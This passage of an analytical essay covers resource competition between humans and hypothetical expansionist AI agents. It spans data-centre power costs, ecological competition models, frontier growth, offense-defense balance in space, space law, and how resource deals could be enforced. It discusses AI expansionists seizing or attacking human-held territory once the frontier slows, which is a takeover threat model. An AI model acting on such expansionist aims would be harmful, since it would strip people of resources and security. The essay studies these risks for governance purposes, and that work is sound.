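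In its prospectus, SpaceX lists expanding computing both on the ground and in orbit among its growth strategies. In the first three months of 2026, the company invested $7.7 billion in its AI business, more than seven times what it invested in its rocket business, although it did not expect to deploy AI satellites for at least another year and a half. An investor that equalized its returns across locations would invest in much the same way while launches remained expensive.

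Some work would also stay on the ground for technical reasons. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and today's laser links between satellites are far too slow for that. Google reached 1.6 terabits per second in a laboratory test of a faster link, but a training cluster would need many such links at once. Answering users' questions does suit separate satellites, because each request is independent.

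Parts of orbit are also already crowded. The most useful orbits for solar power are among those with the most debris, and a million more satellites would make collisions harder to avoid for everyone already there. Although data centres in orbit would be harder to steal from, they would be easier to destroy, so countries that relied on them would have another reason to worry about anti-satellite weapons. The environmental benefit is uncertain too. According to Scientific American, Starcloud claims that an orbital data centre would have a tenth of the carbon emissions of a gas-powered one on land, but researchers at Saarland University have published calculations that challenge such benefits.

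Orbital computing is still far too small to ease pressure on Earth. SpaceX would need about 440,000 of its 120-kilowatt satellites just to absorb the growth in data-centre demand that the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030. If launches become cheap, orbital computing could ease pressure on places where data centres would otherwise be built, but it would add to the pressure on orbits.

### New power or the existing grid

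A company can also look for a frontier on Earth by building its own power supply instead of competing for electricity that others already use. Forethought estimates that a site with its own solar panels and gas turbines costs about 2 percent less than one on the grid, and that an off-grid site with full battery backup costs 13 percent more.

Remote solar comes closest to using resources that nobody else wants, though it takes a lot of land. As a rough illustration, panels that average a fifth of their maximum output would need a capacity of 5 gigawatts to supply one gigawatt around the clock. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover 100 square kilometres, about the area of Paris. That might bother few people in an empty desert, but it might start a new dispute near a town.

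Gas is quicker to install, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, used it to start its first Memphis data centre in 122 days. The IEA expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But about four-fifths of the American projects it tracked by satellite had not begun clearing land. A site that relies on its own turbines needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers have waiting lists of several years, so a data centre that leaves the grid may still delay a power station that would supply other customers.

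Whether a nuclear power deal adds to supply or draws on what others already use depends largely on whether the reactor is already running. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019 and would reopen for the purpose, restoring lost supply. Amazon has a contract for up to 1,920 megawatts from Susquehanna, also in Pennsylvania, which was already supplying the grid. That contract commits existing supply to one buyer, and other customers may have to pay for a replacement.

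The IEA finds that most data centre operators still prefer to connect to the grid despite these options. The grid is reliable, and other customers have already paid for most of it.

### How a newcomer raises its neighbours' bills

The clearest evidence of pressure comes from PJM, which runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey. PJM holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available when demand is high. All winning stations receive the same price, so a small increase in demand can raise costs for everybody.

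In an illustrative auction, customers buy 100 units of electricity at $50 each, for a total of $5,000. Data centres then ask for another 5 units, and the price of every unit rises to $150 because only expensive power stations are left. The data centres pay $750, and the original customers now pay $15,000 for the same 100 units, although nobody has taken any electricity from them.

Writing for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) reports in *Data centers and your electric bills* that the price in PJM's capacity auction rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in 2024–25 to $329.17 in 2026–27. For a household that used 2 kilowatts at peak times, this would raise the yearly cost of capacity from about $21 to $240. Electricity supply prices for customers of the two main Illinois utilities are 29 to 50 percent higher than two years ago. Sherman adds that blocking a data centre locally doesn't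 protect residents' bills, because the auction covers the whole region.

PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The industry denies that it is the cause of rising bills (Hurdle, 2026, *Pennsylvania Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills*).

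The industry has a better case in regions with electricity to spare. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour has to cover $100 of those costs. A data centre that buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours reduces this to $80 for everyone. The IEA makes the same general point, but warns that the benefit disappears where supply is tight or the grid needs new equipment. PJM's prices suggest that its region is one of those places.

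Rules could change the result. PJM has proposed that, from June 2027, large new customers must either arrange their own capacity or accept being the first to lose power in an emergency. PJM would leave customers who accept that risk out of the demand that sets the auction price (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). Like Moravec's tax on dangerous plants, the rule would push growth towards new resources by making the old ones harder to use.

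The proposal still needed federal approval in August 2026, and the next auction was due on 9 December. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked for a delay. PJM wanted to go ahead, citing existing price caps and the disruption a delay would cause (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026). Some of the demand at issue may never exist, because some of the data centres in the forecasts are speculative.

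Other disputes are more local. Brown (2026), in *AI Boom Drives Fight Over Electric Bills*, describes how officials in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. disagree over who should pay for billions of dollars of new power infrastructure. Residents in Illinois have filled public meetings to object to noise and water use. Cooling systems that evaporate water can strain a dry area's supply, but those that reuse it often need more electricity, so solving one complaint may worsen another. Forethought cites an industry tracker's finding that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025.

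These objections make settled places more expensive for developers, as conflict did in the earlier example, and can push them to remote sites or into orbit. But they can also push a project into a poorer town with less power to object. Energy growth can ease pressure on settled places where it pays for new supply, but in tight markets such as PJM it has so far added heavily to it.

### Fast firms and efficient firms

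Markets allow a closer comparison with ecology, because sociologists have studied companies with ecological models for decades. Jack Brittain and John Freeman (1980), in *Organizational Proliferation and Density Dependent Selection*, examined American semiconductor manufacturers. They used a distinction that comes from a standard equation for population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the number the place can support. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to one, and growth depends mainly on r. As N approaches K, growth slows, and the population's ability to live in crowded conditions matters more.

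Brittain and Freeman described two corresponding kinds of firm. An *r-strategist* moves quickly into a new market, while customers are plentiful and rivals are few. A *K-strategist* usually arrives later and wins by producing efficiently. New devices kept opening new markets for semiconductor firms, so r-strategists could move to another market when efficient rivals caught up.

Suppose a startup can sell a new chip within a year at a cost of $8 each, while a large manufacturer needs five years but can make it for $5. The startup sells at $20 for four years. Then the manufacturer enters at $7, and the startup loses money on every sale if it matches that price. It survives only if it has another new product by then. The startup is in the same position as the birch, and neither company has a separate territory, just as neither tree does in the wood.

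Cursor, a young company that makes AI tools for programmers, is an example from the AI industry. It grew up in a market that barely existed a few years ago. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy it in a deal that valued it at $60 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists the acquisition among the reasons SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. The effect on who holds the market is similar to that of a beech shading out other trees, although Cursor was bought rather than driven out.

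Between AI and human workers, however, the roles may be reversed. People created the markets for translation, customer service and computer programming long before AI could do any of it. AI arrives later and competes by doing the same work more cheaply, which makes it the K-strategist. People would then lose the home advantage that a partition relies on.

### New work or old work

In its prospectus, SpaceX values the markets open to it at $28.5 trillion. AI applications for businesses make up $22.7 trillion of that, or about 80 percent, while products and services that depend on space account for $370 billion, just over 1 percent. The totals are sales material and probably generous, but a rocket company had every reason to emphasize space. SpaceX also describes software that would carry out whole digital workflows, largely work that office employees do now. It lists asteroid mining and manufacturing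 in orbit as future markets, which it acknowledges do not exist yet.

Even the computing that SpaceX sells is mostly on the ground. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its data centres. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI revenue that Gerut reports.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined records from a large American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where AI tended to automate tasks rather than help people do them. AI appears to be replacing workers at the entry level, although other changes in hiring could explain part of the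 decline.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) combined official records with surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots. They found no significant change in earnings or working hours. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8 percent of workers, but some of these hardly count as a new frontier, such as teachers checking whether a chatbot had written their students' homework.

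The two results are compatible, since an average over all workers can hide losses among the youngest. Both studies cover AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so they may be a poor guide to the next few years. AI is creating some new work, but the largest opportunities that companies describe are in work people already do.

### Specialists at the edges

Small firms can nevertheless survive beside very large ones. Glenn Carroll's *Concentration and Specialization* (1985) studied local newspapers in American cities. General newspapers competed for the largest group of readers, and the biggest had an advantage because they could spread the cost of reporting and printing over more copies. As a few came to dominate, the remaining general papers were more likely to fail, but specialized papers serving readers at the edges of the market, such as a neighbourhood or people who spoke a particular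 language, did better. Sociologists call this *resource partitioning*.

This is a real partition, but it is the reverse of the one Tipler predicted. The large, growing organizations take the rich centre, and the small ones live on what is left. If AI followed the same pattern, expansionists would hold most of the ordinary economy, and people would keep the parts that expansionists did not think worth taking.

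Those parts might shrink. General-purpose AI is good at adapting one product to many kinds of customer, which weakens the protection that Carroll's specialists had. Suppose 1,000 readers in a city want a newspaper in Polish and would bring in $150,000 a year. A Polish edition would cost the big newspaper $200,000, so it leaves them to a small publisher that can serve them for $120,000. If AI translation cuts the big newspaper's cost to $20,000, the small publisher faces a serious rival for the first time.

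The small publisher would be safer if its readers wanted a paper run by people from the neighbourhood. New markets can also help workers by giving them other jobs or making what they buy cheaper. But AI growth in markets now does both, and it first puts pressure on people trying to enter occupations where others already work.

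## What happens when the frontier slows or fills

If AI agents ran self-repairing factories, few patches would fall empty. An expansionist would then need new ones, such as asteroids that better rockets bring within reach or markets that new products create. Whether the frontier stayed open, as premise 4 requires, would depend on how fast it grew.

### How fast the frontier has to grow

Suppose that the number of patches grows by a fraction g each year and that new patches start out empty. A species with 500 of 1,000 patches holds half of them, but if the region grows to 1,080 patches, the same 500 are only 46 percent. Growth reduces every species' share at the rate g, just as turnover reduces it at the rate m, so m + g replaces m throughout the two-species model. The colonizer keeps a share of the region if

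c₂ > c₁²/(m + g)

In the earlier illustrative example, with c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8, the colonizer died out when turnover was only 0.02. At that turnover, it survives only if m + g is above 0.2²/0.8 = 0.05, so the frontier has to grow by more than 3 percent a year. If the frontier grows by 8 percent a year, the competitor holds half the patches and the colonizer a quarter, the same as in a region of fixed size with turnover of 0.10.

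If the frontier grows by between 2.4 and 3 percent a year, the colonizer's share falls towards zero even as its number of patches keeps rising. Above 18 percent, the same happens to the competitor. People on Earth might not mind a shrinking share, since they lose nothing when somebody builds a factory near Saturn, but they do become weaker relative to the builder.

### The limit set by travel speed

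Colonists who spread in all directions at a fixed top speed fill a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time. Its proportional growth rate is

g = 3t²/t³ = 3/t

That is 30 percent a year after 10 years, 3 percent after 100 and 0.3 percent after 1,000. In the example, the frontier becomes too slow for the colonizer after a century. By about year 250, the colonizer would have around 1 percent of the patches it held at its peak.

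Faster ships would not postpone that date. After a century, colonists traveling at half the speed of light have reached 50 light-years and those at a tenth of light speed have reached 10, but in both cases their territory is growing by 3 percent a year. Faster reproduction would bring the date forward. If both species colonized and lost patches ten times as quickly, the colonizer would need its territory to grow by 30 percent a year, and the sphere grows that fast for only the first 10 years.

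Inside the solar system, the frontier could grow much faster for a while, because each new factory can help build others. The physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* estimates that a self-replicating economy with free labour would double in size roughly every year. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 44 doublings would bring that to the Sun's whole output. That would take about 44 years at one doubling a year, or about a thousand years at 3 percent annual growth. Slower growth would keep the frontier open much longer, but the physicist argues that competition makes such restraint unstable.

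### What the model leaves out

Colonizers would probably do better in space than the equations suggest. The equations mix all patches evenly, so a competitor's colonist from Earth reaches a patch at the edge as easily as one next door. Real colonists would have to cross everything in between. Suppose the competitor follows the colonizer outward at the same speed, 50 years behind, and takes over whatever it reaches. The colonizer holds the outer shell, which is 87.5 percent of the territory in year 100, 14 percent in year 1,000 and 1.5 percent in year 10,000. Its share shrinks toward zero, but the shell is about 160 times larger in year 1,000 than in year 100. If the competitor moves only 80 percent as fast, the colonizer keeps 49 percent of the territory indefinitely.

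The equations also assume that the competitor spreads. In predictions of a partition, humans and bounded agents stay where they are, so c₁ is zero and they cannot displace the colonizer. A slowing frontier is then a problem for the settled party instead. An expansionist that wants to grow by 10 percent a year can get that growth from the expanding sphere for only the first 30 years. Afterwards it has to use its own territory more efficiently, accept slower growth, or take territory from others, as the machines do in Moravec's ending. If it tries to take territory, premise 5 depends on whether settled agents can defend theirs.

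### How long a defender could hold out

Imagine that an expansionist and a settled agent start with equal resources, and that the settled agent can resist any attacker up to 1,000 times richer than itself. That is a very large defensive advantage. If the expansionist grows by 10 percent a year and the settled agent doesn't grow at all, the advantage lasts

ln 1,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72 years

The table shows how this illustrative figure changes with other assumptions.

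| Attacker's growth per year | Defender's growth per year | Richest attacker it can resist | Years of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 1,000 times its own wealth | 72 |
| 10% | none | 1,000,000 times | 145 |
| 100% | none | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 10% | 5% | 1,000 times | 148 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 times | no limit |

Making the defence a thousand times better adds about as much time as growing at half the attacker's rate. A bounded agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to keep growing, even if it has no other use for the resources. Humans would have the same reason, and many would have to live with the consequences of an economy that grew for defence.

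A slower frontier favours the defender. Suppose an attacker must be 1,000 times richer than the defender to win. If the two are equally rich in year 100 and the attacker's wealth grows with the volume of a sphere, it reaches that level only in year 1,000. If it runs out of territory when it is 500 times richer, the defender stays safe for good, provided that methods of attack stop improving too. The slowdown gives an expansionist a reason to attack its neighbours, but it can also stop the expansionist from getting stronger.

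An expansionist could become far more than 1,000 times richer before it ran out of sunlight. If it started with the Earth's share of sunlight and grew by 10 percent a year, it would have all of the Sun's output in about 226 years. A defence that relied on the limited supply of sunlight would have to work against an attacker billions of times richer.

Distance helps more than a fixed ratio does. In the earlier illustration of interstellar travel, just under 10 percent of seeds were lost per light-year. Apply the same loss to weapons, and suppose that an attacker owns every star in every direction and sends everything it has at one target. If there are n stars per cubic light-year, the force that arrives is equivalent to the resources of

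n × ∫ 4πr² e^(−0.1r) dr = 8πn / 0.1³ ≈ 25,000n stars

The Sun's neighbourhood has about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so this comes to about 100 stars. A defender that held one star and could resist an attacker with 1,000 times its resources would be safe from the whole galaxy without growing at all. The result is less secure than it looks, because halving the loss rate would raise the figure to 800 stars, and a patient attacker could accumulate resources for longer. But it shows how distance can make a temporary advantage last.

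An agent in the asteroid belt loses almost nothing on the way to Earth. Its attack would also arrive quickly, since a projectile that travels 250 million kilometres at 50 kilometres a second takes about two months. One launched from 100 light-years away at half the speed of light takes 200 years, and anyone watching could see the launch 100 years before the projectile arrives.

The fixed ratio of 1,000 is a simplification. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) describes how the balance can change as both sides invest more. A defender with 100 guards for 1,000 entrances leaves 900 of them open, and a single team of attackers can use one. If the defender has 1,000 guards, the attackers have to fight their way in. Past a certain level of investment, the defender covers nearly everything and the attacker gains less from choosing where to strike. According to the paper, this may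 happen with drone swarms but probably not with missile defence. The obvious weapons against a planet are fast projectiles, so this effect may not help the Earth much.

### Whether space favours defenders

Hanson assumes that defending a star system is much easier than invading it. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues the opposite, that war in space favors the attacker. On Earth, defenders have nearby supply bases, places to hide and fortified positions, while an invading army weakens as it advances. Space is remote and offers few places to hide, so defenders lose most of these advantages and attackers don't weaken in the same way. Kleitz concludes that a defender's best chance is an immediate counterattack, which he calls a "parallel offensive".

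The two positions are compatible, because Hanson's invaders come from other stars, while Kleitz's countries are both on Earth and fighting over satellites near it. People defending the Earth from an expansionist in the same solar system would be much closer to Kleitz's case. He doesn't think an offensive advantage makes war inevitable, since deterrence and arms control can reduce the temptation to strike first. But deterring an attacker by threatening to strike back requires weapons that can reach it, and humans who had left space to the machines might have none.

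In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is agriculture. On one popular account, farmers replaced hunter-gatherers because farming fed more people per hectare, even though it made their lives worse. A strong defensive advantage is one of three conditions he identifies that could stop such pressure, along with a world government and strong coordination between several powers. He finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them.

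A defensive advantage removes the need to keep up. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi compares it to living on a remote island. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands survived because farmers never arrived, not because they could have beaten the farmers. He suggests that a doomsday weapon might do the same for a country that refused to build highly competitive digital minds, since the country could threaten to blow up the world if attacked. He concedes that calling such a weapon defensive is odd.

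The Andaman Islands also show what happens when an island stops being remote. After the British founded a permanent colony there in 1858, disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from thousands to a few dozen. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island have fared much better. They could not stop the Indian navy with their spears, but they are now safe because India enforces a law that forbids anyone to visit them. People on Earth would have to rely on a far stronger party in the same way if their own defences became useless.

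Assadi is unsure whether space favours defenders. Defenders can see an attack coming, but a small, fast projectile could badly damage a planet and might come from any direction. His host mentions the argument in Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* that victims might not know who had attacked them, which would make retaliation a poor deterrent. Assadi also points out that even if whoever reached a star kept it permanently and nobody ever used violence, the most obsessive grabbers could still end up with most of the stars. The slow replacement of holders under pre-emption is a version of the same problem.

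### Torres and a reply

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, argued in 2018 that colonies in space would probably fight. Colonists would adapt to different worlds and redesign themselves until they became separate species with different minds and political aims. They would struggle to understand each other, and even more to trust each other. All sides would have powerful weapons and no government over them, so each would have reason to strike first. Torres concluded that people should delay colonizing space for as long as possible.

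A government could in principle keep the peace, but Torres doubts that one could work across such distances. In Nautilus, Torres asks what use police would be if they took three weeks to answer a robbery call. A government spread over many light-years would respond far more slowly.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He accused Torres of oversimplifying, conflating different speculative scenarios, and failing to deal properly with postbiological evolution. He also thought an argument against letting colonies become different came dangerously close to an argument against diversity itself, which could appeal to totalitarians. He agreed that anyone planning for the far future should consider the risk of enormous suffering, but he saw a real danger that people would take the sceptics too seriously and delay or prevent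 a flourishing future in space.

Ćirković's point about evolution matters for AI agents because colonies founded by one agent might keep the same goals for a very long time, whereas biological colonists diverge whether they want to or not. But colonies founded by rival agents would differ from the start, which is enough for Torres's argument.

The delays that weaken a government in Torres's argument also weaken an attack. If a government's forces need a century to arrive, an invader from the same place needs at least as long. The delays hardly matter within the solar system, where a radio signal takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so a government with enough force could respond to trouble there in time. Torres's argument is therefore weakest within the solar system, where people would most need a government to protect them from expansionists.

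### The law as it stands

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space and makes each country responsible for what its companies do there, presumably including any AI systems they run. It has no rule for an agent that no country controls. It also doesn't reserve the Earth for people, since there were no AI agents in 1967 that could have occupied it.

*The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine, 2026) argues that the institutions countries built for space during the Cold War no longer work as intended. Replacing them would be difficult because, as The Space Review notes, any change to the formal rules needs agreement among states. The United States has promoted the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles, but China and Russia have declined to sign them and are building their own lunar programme. The Space Review argues for filling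 the gaps with national laws instead, such as a 2015 American act that lets companies own the material they extract in space.

National laws that define what a mining company owns can't stop a country from taking most of the solar system before others get there. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a country that gets far ahead in AI and produces 90 percent of the world's output. If it gained no new resources, other countries would eventually copy its technology and catch up. If it took 90 percent of the solar system before then, its lead could become permanent without it attacking anyone. It might take more than 90 percent if arriving first gave it an advantage, though other countries might see this coming and intervene.

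They might also find it hard to compete. A November 2026 Forethought podcast episode discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the United States could use that capacity to keep rivals out of space. The rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites, so a race for the frontier could begin with an attack on a settled place.

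### Dividing space in advance

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recommends working out now how to allocate property in space or settle disputes over it, and how to restrict weapons there. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the first owners of star systems could in principle hold them indefinitely if the systems are easy to defend. Even if owners later traded or gave some away, the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

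*How to make the future better* suggests postponing large-scale mining and settlement in space to keep options open, which conflicts with Noah Smith's proposal to develop space quickly. Delay would keep expansionists on Earth longer, competing with everyone else for land and electricity. But in the earlier example, even a frontier a thousand times larger protected the Earth for only about 35 more years, whereas an enforceable rule might protect it permanently. A delay of some years would be worthwhile if governments used the time to create such a rule, but probably harmful otherwise.

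How governments hand out space would also matter. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares auctioning stars with giving every citizen a tradeable claim to them. Governments already auction the radio spectrum, which nobody used to own, and the first American auction raised more than $600 million. Free claims have a bad precedent, although they look fairer. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich.

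Claims to the Earth could also be sold. Even if a law reserved land for people, an expansionist could legally buy it from owners who needed money. As a safeguard for claims to future resources, Forethought considers capping how much anyone may trade away, perhaps at 10 percent. For the Earth, a stricter rule might forbid all sales to expansionists, which would bring people closer to the position of holders that never lose a patch. It would also stop poor landowners from accepting very good offers, so some people would dislike it.

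### When to bargain

The Forethought paper gives an example of why such agreements are easier to reach early. Two great powers each control 10 units of resources. If they race for dominance, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it owns, so its utility is the logarithm of its resources. If a power has a probability p of winning, it values the race as much as a guaranteed

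10,000^p × 1^(1−p) = 10,000^p units

At even odds, that is only 100 units, and both powers would much prefer to split the total, 5,000 each. The table extends the example to other odds.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |

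The best deal the weaker side can get gets worse as the other side pulls ahead, so people who wanted a large part of space would have to ask for it before anyone knew who would win.

People who wanted only the Earth could wait longer. Even an expansionist that valued every unit of resources equally and had a 99.9 percent chance of winning would give up to about a thousandth of everything to avoid the race. The Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so if sunlight is the measure of resources, the expansionist would gain by conceding the Earth until its chance of losing fell below about one in two billion.

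Keeping the deal is the harder part. As Forethought recognizes, once one side is confident it could take most resources for itself, it has a strong reason to break its promise, and sanctions and a bad reputation will matter little to it. An agreement made while people were strong would need some means of keeping it in force after they became weak.

### Who could enforce the rules

The Forethought paper discusses several ways for great powers to enforce an agreement on resources. For example, they could grow in proportion, with each side retaliating if the other grew too fast. This works only if they can observe each other, care enough about the future, and can prevent any single breach from being decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 served the last purpose by limiting missile defences, so that the United States and the Soviet Union both remained vulnerable. Proportional growth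 suits two expansionists, but it would fail for a partition in which one side stays the same size.

A time limit might make an agreement easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But people who were steadily falling behind an expansionist would negotiate each review from a weaker position than the last. Both sides might also race to gain strength before the deadline.

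Two other mechanisms could suit unequal parties better. Each side could put AI systems in charge of its own compliance, with the power to punish that side for cheating, and let the other side inspect them. Or the parties could jointly build a separate force, controlled by AI systems, that would enforce the agreement against anyone. Historically, such a force would have been extremely valuable to capture, but Forethought suggests that designers could in principle make an AI enforcer's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. Nobody can do that reliably today. The enforcer would also have to grow with the strongest expansionist, or a fixed advantage would run out, as in the defence calculation.

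*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, OscarD, worried that dividing the universe between two powers would lead to threats, war and a wasteful race. He preferred a single superintelligent AI that would give both countries some influence and wouldn't need an outside enforcer. Michael Dickens replied that countries able to cooperate that well should agree not to build superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely. That agreement would protect the Earth by preventing powerful expansionists from existing.

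A government could also try to keep expansionists from leaving. In his blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to consider banning interstellar colonies, because independent colonies could undo its controls on population, competition and changing values. But a single group that escaped and kept spreading could defeat the ban. If each of 100 settlements had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of escaping in any year, the ban would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. While it lasted, it would close the frontier and leave the expansionists at home with everyone else.
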